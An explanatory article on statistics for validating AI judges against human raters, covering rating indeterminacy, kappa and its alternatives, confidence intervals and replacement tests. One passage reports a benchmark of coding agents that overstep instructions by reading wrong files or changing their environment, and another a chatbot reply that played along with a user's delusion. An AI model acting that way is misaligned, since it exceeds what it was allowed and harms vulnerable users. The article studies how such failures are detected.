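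Some of that rise must reflect corrected mistakes, since an expert may have missed a repeated word. Some may also reflect deference, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average. Either way, 0.71 measures how well the experts agreed after comparing ratings, so it is not a fair benchmark for a judge that works alone.

It helps to check how often raters agree on each criterion before combining their scores. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, had three people score its answers from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on 89.7% of items for groundedness, which is whether the source documents support the answer, but on only 55.8% for correctness, where they often split between 1 and 2. The study treats the combined labels as a stable reference for its AI judge. This is convincing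 for groundedness, but when the judge differs from the combined label on correctness, it may well agree with one of the raters.

Combining ratings reduces noise, but the combined label can still be wrong. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns against treating a classifier's score against the labels of one rater, or a panel of three or five, as its score against the true labels. The gap between the two scores depends on how well the raters agree and how accurate the classifier is, and noisy labels can sometimes make a judge look better than it is.

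### When more than one rating is reasonable

Majority votes and averages both assume that each rater had one answer in mind. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a rater thinks several answers are reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the item lacks context, the criterion is vague, or people fundamentally disagree about it.

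Most studies use forced choice, where raters must select exactly one option. The alternative is a response set, where raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, judge whether each of two comments is toxic. The first comment is a sarcastic joke between people who may or may not be friends. Both raters think "yes" and "no" are defensible, but when forced to choose, Ana says yes and Ben says no. The second comment is a blunt political insult. Ana is sure it is toxic, and Ben is sure it is not.

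When forced to choose, the two raters split on both comments, with one yes and one no for each. Their response sets differ, because both raters would accept either verdict on the joke, but each would accept only their own verdict on the insult. A judge scored against the forced choices gets 50% agreement in both cases.

More raters would not solve this. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains why by separating three influences on a rating: how people interpret the item, the mistakes they make, and how they choose when forced to pick one option. In matrix form:

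*O* = *F*(*E*θ\*)

Here θ\* gives the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each set of options. *E* contains the probabilities of marking the wrong set. *F* contains the probabilities of picking each single option from a set. *O* is the resulting distribution of forced choices, which is usually all the researcher has.

Suppose that, for some comment, 20% of careful raters would accept only "toxic", 30% only "not toxic" and 50% either. One in ten of those who would accept either is in a hurry and overlooks "toxic", so 35% appear to accept only "not toxic" and 45% either. When forced to choose, people who accept both labels pick "toxic" one time in five, which adds 9 percentage points to the 20% who accept only "toxic". The final vote is 29% "toxic", although 70% of careful raters consider that label reasonable. The votes would be the same if 29% of raters firmly said "toxic"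 and 71% firmly said "not toxic". Adding a thousand raters would give a more precise estimate of the 29%, but would not distinguish between these two populations.

This affects which judge a researcher selects. Imagine that Ana and Ben rate 100 comments, on 80 of which they have the same clear view. On the other 20 they would accept either verdict, but when forced to choose they both give the writer the benefit of the doubt. Two judges rate the same comments:

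| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly harmless comments | All correct | All correct |
| 20 clearly toxic comments | Misses 5 | All correct |
| 20 borderline comments | Says "not toxic" | Says "toxic" |
| Agreement with the forced choices | 95% | 80% |
| Verdicts that the raters consider reasonable | 95% | 100% |

Standard validation picks A, which misses a quarter of the clearly toxic comments. If the website wants to remove everything that most raters could reasonably call toxic, B makes the right decision every time and A only 75% of the time. A is better if the website would rather leave borderline comments up. Forced choice leaves the handling of borderline comments to the raters' habits, so Guerdan and colleagues ask the evaluator to set a threshold instead. A comment counts as toxic when more than the chosen share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets.

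The final paper tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, and the problem occurred on many of the tasks. In one example from the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. The comparison assumes that response sets capture what the evaluator wants. Someone who only needs to predict which option people will choose has less reason to collect them.

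A researcher with existing forced-choice data doesn't have to collect all the ratings again. According to the repository, about 100 ratings collected in both formats are enough to estimate the response sets reasonably well. Clearer definitions and more context reduce indeterminacy, though they rarely eliminate it for qualities such as helpfulness. For a yes/no question, marking both options may be easier than deciding between them, but a long list of options probably takes raters more time.

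For simplicity, the method assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate, but the 2023 safety study suggests that rates differ. Of the 19 raters who took part in two phases of that study, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

### Error or real disagreement

Asking the same rater the same question again is one way to tell noise from a difference of opinion. If a rater first calls a reply safe and later calls it unsafe, with no new information, at least one answer was probably careless or a guess. If two raters disagree and each gives the same answer every time, rating more carefully is unlikely to make them agree.

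Adjudication also suits some criteria better than others. It makes sense for factual consistency, where a rating can be checked against the definition and the article. A crowd worker who marks a summary down for consistency because it repeats a word, for example, has made a mistake. For relevance, adjudication may force raters into a single answer when several are reasonable, because two careful readers can disagree about which parts of a news story are important. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) reports that agreement among the human ratings in SummEval, measured by alpha, was 0.80 for consistency but only 0.41 for relevance.

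Real disagreement among raters can be what the researcher needs to measure. Suppose 5% of people find one chatbot joke offensive and 45% find another offensive. A company that wants to know how the public will receive the jokes should care about that difference. A majority vote labels both "not offensive", so a judge that gives both that label is scored as correct. If the reference label keeps the percentages, the judge has to predict them, and it loses marks if it can't distinguish the two jokes.

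## Cohen's kappa and other corrections for chance agreement

Two raters who never read the answers will still agree on some of them. If each says "yes" at random to half the items, they will match on about 50%, and if each says "yes" to 95%, they will match on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

### How to calculate kappa

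Suppose a person and an AI judge each decide whether 100 responses meet a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use these counts in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, a guide to the statistics in validation studies:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person: not met | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The observed agreement, *p_o*, is (40 + 30) / 100, or 0.70. The chance agreement, *p_e*, comes from the totals. The person marks 50% of the responses "met" and the judge marks 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "met" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the responses and on "not met" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so *p_e* is 0.50.

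That leaves 1 − *p_e* as the most a judge could add to chance agreement. Kappa is the share of this amount that the judge achieves:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa is negative when the person and the judge agree less often than chance would produce.

The correction matters more when a label is rare. If only 10 of the 100 responses meet the criterion, and the judge identifies 5 of them with no false positives, agreement is 95%, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, and kappa is 0.09 / 0.14, or 0.64. A judge that labels every response "not met" agrees with the person on 90% of them, but its chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

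The 2023 MT-Bench figures can be roughly corrected for chance using the agreement rates expected from random guessing. Without ties, 85% agreement becomes (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. With ties, 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.49. The second result is lower mainly because three options leave a judge more room to improve on guessing. Cohen's kappa would instead use how often the judge and the humans actually chose each option. This would change the result with ties only slightly, because about 24% of all verdicts were ties. If the two answers shared the rest equally, chance agreement would be 35% and the result 0.48.

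### High agreement with a low kappa

Two examiners in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), 52 of them "yes", but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers changed the 53 agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. When nearly every item gets the same label, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements can lower observed agreement to the chance level, where kappa is zero.

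Critics consider this a defect. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, kappa assumes that raters guess on every item, which is not how people rate. Two experts may call almost every case negative because almost every case is negative, yet kappa treats most of their agreement as chance.

Two common alternatives to Cohen's kappa calculate chance agreement differently. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets it at 50% for yes/no verdicts, so the coefficient equals 2*p_o* − 1. AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, keeps kappa's formula but replaces *p_e* with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' "yes" rates. Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some items and are certain about the others, and that a more even split of labels indicates more guessing. His chance term therefore shrinks as a label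 becomes rarer, while Cohen's grows.

Some studies of AI judges have switched to these measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports PABAK and AC1 instead. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-4o's and people's judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search. In groups of items where one label dominated, kappa fell towards zero but AC1 did not.

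Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that AC1's baseline for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two independent raters with the same "yes" rate would *disagree*, which makes it an odd choice. In their example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of the items. Each says "no" to only 10%, so they can disagree on at most 20%. If they never say "no" to the same item, they agree on 80%, the minimum possible, and kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is 0.76.

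The earlier examples show the same problem:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels, 30 errors | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Rare label, finds 5 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Rare label, always says "not met" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A judge that ignores the responses scores 0.89 on AC1. Vach and Gerke's argument is therefore stronger when a judge is meant to find rare failures, because a high score should require finding some. The critics are right that a low kappa is hard to interpret alone, since it may depend on a handful of items.

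Reporting agreement separately for each label avoids much of the difficulty, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends. For the "met" label, the formula is:

positive agreement = 2 × both "met" / (2 × both "met" + disagreements)

This is the same as the F1 score for that label. The judge that found 5 of the 10 rare cases scores 10 / 15, or 0.67, on "met" and 0.97 on "not met". The judge that always outputs "not met" scores 0 on "met" and 0.95 on "not met", and the 0 shows that it misses every rare case.

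It is also easy to blame the paradox for a judge's real failures. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked three judges for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions. Three annotators labelled 200 agent runs, and the researchers took the majority label. The kappas were:

| Judge | Read the wrong files | Failed the task | Changed the environment | Wasted resources |
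|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.37 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the values below zero largely to the paradox, because agents rarely changed their environment or wasted resources. But a value near zero can still mean that the judge is useless for finding these violations. If the annotators flagged 4 of the 200 runs and a judge flagged 4 different ones, the judge would have missed every violation, but the two would still agree on 96% of the runs and kappa would be −0.02.

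The paradox also can't explain why Claude and DeepSeek did little or no better than chance in the first column. All three judges were scored against the same human labels, and Gemini's 0.85 shows that those labels varied enough for a good judge to score well.

### What counts as "substantial" agreement

Researchers often describe kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
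|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. The divisions are still in use, for example in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies them to the agreement between two AI models that labelled research papers.

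Descriptions of kappa such as "slight" and "substantial" don't reflect how common the labels are or what will happen if the judge is wrong. With seven disagreements in each case, the eye examiners would have "slight" agreement on the original eyes and "substantial" agreement on the rebalanced ones. A kappa of 0.70 might be enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot but dangerously low for a filter that screens medical advice.

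The scale's labels are even less suitable for other coefficients. AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher, so Vach and Gerke say researchers should not apply the scale to it. If they did, the judge that always outputs "not met" would be described as having "almost perfect" agreement with the person.

### Several statistics, one number

Rao and Callison-Burch show that five common coefficients are always equal for yes/no verdicts: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The only exception is when one rater gives every item the same label, which leaves all five undefined. Validation studies often list several coefficients, but for yes/no verdicts, reporting more than one of these five adds no evidence.

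Write TP for the items both raters call "met", TN for those both call "not met", FP for those only the judge calls "met", and FN for those only the person does. Then:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TN + FP)]

When every value is 0 or 1, Pearson's correlation equals the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Spearman's rho also gives the same result, because it is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. With only two values, all the 0s share one rank and all the 1s share another, so ranking relabels the values without changing the correlation.

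Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. The raters order a pair the same way when one item is a TP and the other a TN, and in opposite ways when one is an FP and the other an FN. The numerator is the number of same-order pairs minus the number of opposite-order pairs, or TP × TN − FP × FN, and the denominator corrects for ties. All five coefficients are 0.41 for the first table in this section.

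Kappa differs slightly. With *A* = (TP + FN)(TN + FN) and *B* = (TP + FP)(TN + FP), the two formulas are:

κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / (*A* + *B*)

φ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / (2√(*AB*))

Because *A* + *B* is never smaller than 2√(*AB*), kappa is never further from zero than phi. They are equal when the judge and the person say "met" equally often, or when both coefficients are zero. The gap between them is therefore the penalty that kappa applies when the judge and the person use the label at different rates.

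This penalty can change which judge looks better. Here are two judges on 100 responses, 20 of which people consider harmful:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses found | 20 | 11 |
| Harmful responses missed | 0 | 9 |
| False alarms | 30 | 9 |
| Agreement | 70% | 82% |
| Phi | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Scott's pi | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Judge 1 has the higher phi and Judge 2 the higher kappa. In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) prefer MCC, which is equivalent to phi here, because kappa can give the worse of two classifiers a higher score when labels are unbalanced. Which judge is worse in this example depends on how the flags are used. Judge 1 is better if people will review everything it flags, while Judge 2 might be better if the system removes flagged responses automatically.

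*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite criticism, that kappa penalizes differences in label rates too little. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate, so it treats some of the difference between those rates as given. The paper instead uses Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the two raters' average rate. Switching to pi lowers Judge 1's score further and leaves Judge 2's unchanged.

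In tests on trivia answers, Scott's pi was a better guide than percentage agreement to how close a judge's overall score for a model was to the human score. Judges with over 90% agreement could give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. When pi was above 0.80, the difference was at most about 5 points.

None of these coefficients shows whether a judge's errors are misses or false alarms. If Judge 1 had 30 misses and no false alarms, its phi, kappa and pi would stay the same. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the four counts, or at least precision (the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of truly "met" items that the judge marks "met").

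They also examined how 24 papers on AI judges report agreement. Eleven mainly concerned graded scores, seven pairwise choices and three yes/no verdicts, and the other three used panels of judges or mixed tasks. The papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients can differ, so the survey is weak evidence that researchers often report the same number under several names. It is better evidence of poor reporting, because papers treated ties, invalid outputs and refusals differently and rarely explained why.

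### When a judge can't decide

Many judges can answer "cannot assess" when a response doesn't contain enough information. Before calculating agreement, a researcher has to decide what to do with these verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch compare three options using one set of 100 items:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Person: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
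| Person: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave these items out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Leaving out items that either rater marked "cannot assess" measures how well the judge and the person agree when both give a verdict. Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" measures whether they agree that a response has met the criterion. Keeping all three labels also measures whether they agree about which responses lack the information needed for a verdict.

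The differences here are small, but they can be much larger if a judge skips the hardest items. Researchers should therefore report coverage, the share of items that remain (70% in this example), alongside agreement. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that skips 40% of the items isn't comparable with the same kappa from one that skips 5%.

Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" also hides the difference between abstaining and giving a negative verdict. A medical judge that answers "cannot assess" when asked whether a dose is safe would get the same score as one that confidently rates the dose unsafe. This may be fine if both verdicts send the response to a doctor, but not if the goal is to test whether the judge abstains when it should.

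### Kappa for ordered scales

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On a scale from 1 to 5, scoring an answer 4 when a person gave it a 5 counts the same as scoring it 1. Weighted kappa makes larger differences count for more:

κ_w = 1 − Σ*w_ij o_ij* / Σ*w_ij e_ij*

Here *o_ij* is the share of items that the person scored *i* and the judge scored *j*, and *e_ij* is the share expected by chance. The weight *w_ij* is the distance between the two scores for linear weights and the square of that distance for quadratic weights. A two-point disagreement therefore counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement under linear weights and four times as much under quadratic weights.

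Take two judges that score 100 answers from 1 to 3. Like the person, both give 30 answers a 1, 40 a 2 and 30 a 3, and both match the person on 60 answers. One judge is always a single point away when it disagrees, while the other is always two points away:

| Size of every error | Agreement | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 60% | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
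| Two points | 60% | 0.39 | 0.05 | −0.33 |

The right weights depend on how much a large error matters, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results. They also need to report which weights they used, because the first judge's score could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the weights.

Weighting kappa doesn't remove the paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, weighted kappas between two annotators were unstable for qualities where most ratings were the same. For a count that varied more from case to case, kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

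Rank correlation measures whether a judge orders items as humans do, so it can be high even when kappa is low. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan et al., 2025), a study of legal search at Bloomberg, compared several judges with human experts. LLaMA2-70B matched the experts exactly on only 26% of ratings and had a kappa of 0.07, but its Spearman correlation was 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73. It probably put the documents in a similar order to the experts but used the rating scale differently. This would be good enough for sorting search results, but not for removing every document rated below 3.

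### More than two raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and corrects for chance using the overall frequency of each label. Suppose three raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 items and split two to one on the other 30, where only one of the three pairs agrees. Observed agreement is then 0.70 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.80. If half of all the verdicts are "met", chance agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60.

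Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, because it combines all raters' label frequencies to estimate chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against using the name "Cohen's kappa" for a coefficient that estimates chance agreement this way.

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. For yes/no verdicts from *R* raters on *N* items, with no ratings missing, Rao and Callison-Burch give its exact relation to Fleiss' kappa:

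α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (*NR*)

In the example, alpha is 0.60 + 0.40 / 300, or 0.601, so reporting both would add nothing. Alpha is more useful when some raters skipped items, because it can handle missing ratings, or when the scale is ordered, because it can give larger disagreements more weight.

The paradox affects these measures too. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking agreement for each category separately, since a good overall figure can hide poor agreement on one category.

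### One kappa or one per criterion

A checklist judge gives several verdicts on each response. A researcher can pool them all into one kappa or calculate a kappa for each criterion, and the results can be very different.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) did both in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They wrote 16 messages from imagined users with psychosis, based on published case descriptions, and collected replies from four chatbots. In one message, the user claims to have magical powers and to see green shadows that want to steal those powers. Llama suggested creating a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier.

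Two people assessed the 64 replies against seven yes/no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to recommend professional help. Each rater gave 448 verdicts, and the kappa between them was 0.80. They then discussed each disagreement and agreed on a final label. Clinicians helped develop the criteria, but the raters had no clinical training.

The overall kappa with the final human labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the individual criteria and judges. Gemini had a kappa of 1.00 and the majority vote 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but the majority vote had only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion or gave advice in line with it.

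Reese and colleagues find the result promising because they consider the referral criterion arguably the most important. That criterion is also the easiest to check, because a reader only has to look for a recommendation. The embellishment criterion should catch advice like Llama's about the barrier, but a company that relied on the overall 0.74 might not realise that the vote was unreliable on embellishment.

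Pooling criteria can also raise kappa for a judge that ignores the replies and answers only according to how common each criterion is. Suppose 80% of replies meet criterion A and 5% meet criterion B. A judge that always says "yes" to A and "no" to B has a kappa of 0 on each. Across both criteria, it agrees with people 87.5% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, so the pooled kappa is 0.75.

Averaging the separate kappas avoids this, though it gives a rare criterion as much influence as a common one. If the judge's final output is a pass or fail for the whole response, agreement on that result also matters. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three figures when a checklist has more than a few criteria.

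### How precise the estimate is

A kappa from 100 items only estimates the kappa the judge would get on all similar items. For the first table in this section, where kappa was 0.40, Rao and Callison-Burch's variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.58. On the Landis–Koch scale, that interval runs from near the bottom of "fair" to near the top of "moderate".

The bootstrap estimates such an interval by computer. The researcher draws 100 items at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They calculate kappa for this sample, then repeat the process perhaps 2,000 times, as in *Whose Safety?*. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

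With a checklist, the researcher should draw whole responses and keep all the verdicts on each one together. A judge that misreads a response may get several criteria wrong at once, so the verdicts aren't independent, and drawing them separately usually makes the interval too narrow.

The psychosis study's 448 verdicts cover only 64 replies, with seven verdicts on each. For a kappa of 0.60 with balanced labels, 448 independent verdicts would give a confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67. If the seven verdicts on each reply were always right or wrong together, the effective sample would be 64 and the interval about 0.40 to 0.80. The correct width is probably between these two. The replies may not be independent either, because four of them answer each message, so resampling whole messages would be safer than resampling replies.

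Comparing two judges requires a confidence interval for the difference between their kappas, with both judges scored on the same items in each resample. In the psychosis study, Gemini's kappa was 0.01 higher than that of the three-judge majority vote. That difference amounts to about two of the 448 verdicts, which is too few to show that Gemini alone is better than the majority vote.

Rare labels cause a further problem. If human raters gave a label to only 2 of 100 items, about 13% of the draws will contain neither item. Kappa is then 0 if the judge uses the label on some of the drawn items, and undefined if it doesn't, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. Silently discarding the undefined draws will produce a misleading interval. It is better to report the number of undefined draws, and to collect more examples of the rare label before drawing conclusions about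 it.

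## Tests of whether a judge can stand in for a human rater

People often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with human raters at least as often as the raters agree with each other, which suggests that the judge is as good as another rater. Zheng and colleagues made this argument for GPT-4 in 2023.

But the two averages can be equal even if the judge makes mistakes that people almost never make. Several newer tests therefore replace a human rater with the judge and check what changes.

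### What the averages hide

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, compared people and a model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Five people had decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

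| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between human and model majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to do as well as a person, but its advantage comes from the items people disagree on. When all five people agreed, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time.

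The 1.00 in the table exaggerates the gap because the researchers selected items on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The published shares allow a rough but fairer comparison. Four of the five people, chosen at random, agree with each other on about 63% of all items. The fifth person agrees with them on 92% of those items and the model on 88%, so the model is behind by 4 points instead of 11.

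The same pattern appeared in SummEval. For coherence, alpha was 0.55 between the experts and 0.49 between their median rating and Mistral Large's. On the 12% of summaries that all three experts rated the same, the model's alpha was only 0.35. One reason, visible in a chart of the ratings, was that the model hardly ever gave a 5 and never gave a 1, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

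Even random labels can look human on items that divide people. Suppose two people label 100 items "yes" or "no" and agree on 50 of them, and a computer labels the same items by flipping a coin:

| Items | The two people agree | The coin agrees with a given person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on which the people agree | 100% | 50% |
| 50 on which they differ | 0% | 50% |
| All 100 | 50% | 50% |

When two people give opposite answers, the coin always matches one of them, so on those items it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. If the two people agreed on 90 of 100 items, their agreement would be 90% and the coin's would still be 50%. Elangovan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations and recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

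Comparing a judge with a majority vote also gives the judge an advantage, because a majority is less erratic than one person. If raters are each right on 80% of yes/no items and make their mistakes independently, two of them agree 68% of the time. The majority of three is right 90% of the time, so a judge that is also right on 80% of items, with independent mistakes, agrees with the majority 74% of the time. The judge appears to beat human–human agreement by 6 points, although it is no more accurate than any of the raters.

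Comparing a judge with the majority vote instead of a single rater can reverse the result. In 36 comparisons from MT-Bench between answers by Claude v1 and GPT-3.5, alpha between the human raters was 0.40. GPT-4's alpha was 0.54 against the majority vote but 0.34 against a single rater, so it looked better than a person on the first measure and worse on the second. A researcher who reported only the majority-vote figure would draw the wrong conclusion, though with only 36 comparisons neither difference is reliable.

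### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison would score the judge and a human rater against the same other people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* does this for each rater in turn. Its developers recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Hold out one rater.

2. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the held-out rater. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.

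3. Record who did better. Let *d* be 1 if the held-out rater did better, −1 if the judge did, and 0 if they tied. The average of *d* over all items is the judge's shortfall.

4. Choose a margin, ε, for how large a shortfall is acceptable. The developers suggest 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts.

5. Run a paired *t*-test of whether the shortfall is below the margin:

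   *t* = (*d̄* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *d̄* is the average shortfall, *s* is the standard deviation of *d*, and *n* is the number of items. The judge "wins" against this rater if *t* is negative enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

6. Repeat for every rater, with a stricter standard of proof because there are several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

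In an invented example of the test, three raters decide whether each of 100 replies is polite. They all agree on 80 replies, and the judge contradicts them on 6 of these. On the other 20, one rater disagrees with the other two.

When the test holds out rater A, only two kinds of reply affect the comparison between A and the judge. A does better on the 6 replies where the judge contradicts all three raters, and the judge does better on replies where it agrees with B and C but A does not. If B and C disagree with each other, any label matches exactly one of them, so A and the judge tie.

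| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies on which this rater is the odd one out | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Replies on which the judge does better | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Replies on which the rater does better | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average shortfall | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| *p*-value with a margin of 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| *p*-value with a margin of 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

For rater A, *s* is 0.30, so with a margin of 0.10, *t* is (0.03 − 0.10) / 0.03, or −2.33. The judge wins against all three raters and passes. With a margin of 0.05, it wins against none, because the correction for multiple tests requires the smallest *p*-value to be below about 0.009, and it is not. The judge can therefore pass or fail with the same verdicts, depending on the margin.

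The developers also report an advantage probability, which is how often the judge does at least as well as a held-out rater. In this example it is 94%, but almost all of that comes from ties. The judge does strictly better than rater A on only 3 replies.

The developers tried six models on ten datasets. With a basic prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, the two datasets that researchers most often use to justify AI judges. The MT-Bench result is weaker than it looks because most items had only two raters, so holding one out left a single person to compare with, and the test had few items per rater. On SummEval, two models reached an average winning rate of at least one half once their prompts included four rated examples.

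Passing can also be misleading when nearly every item gets the same score. Mistral 7B passed on SummEval's consistency ratings, where the experts gave a 5 in 89% of cases, because it also gave mostly 5s. Yet across SummEval its scores correlated only 0.12 with the human scores. The test's developers suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would make such a judge much less likely to pass.

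Other studies have also used the test. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, had three graduate students label 50 items for each of two tasks. With a margin of 0.15, one judge won against two of the students and the other against all three, so both passed. The test suits a small team like this one, but not a large crowd in which each person rates only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who each rated 10 pairs, far too few to test each person separately. It reported the advantage probability instead, which avoids that requirement but gives no clear pass or fail.

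### Whether the judge stands out among the raters

Two other tests from 2025 check whether a judge's ratings look like those of another member of the group. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three people and 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models achieved. The researchers then compared its average kappa with the people's kappas:

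*z* = (κ_judge − mean human κ) / standard deviation of the human κ values

A model counted as "human-like" if *z* was between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if *z* was above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent, which put 27 in the top tier.

The weak point is the standard deviation, which comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of people. Suppose these are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. A judge with a kappa of 0.77 then has a *z* of −3.7 and fails. If they are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the average is the same, but the same judge has a *z* of −0.7 and passes, only because the kappas between people vary more. Labelling more items would not solve this, because the formula uses the spread between those kappas, not how precisely the study estimated each one.

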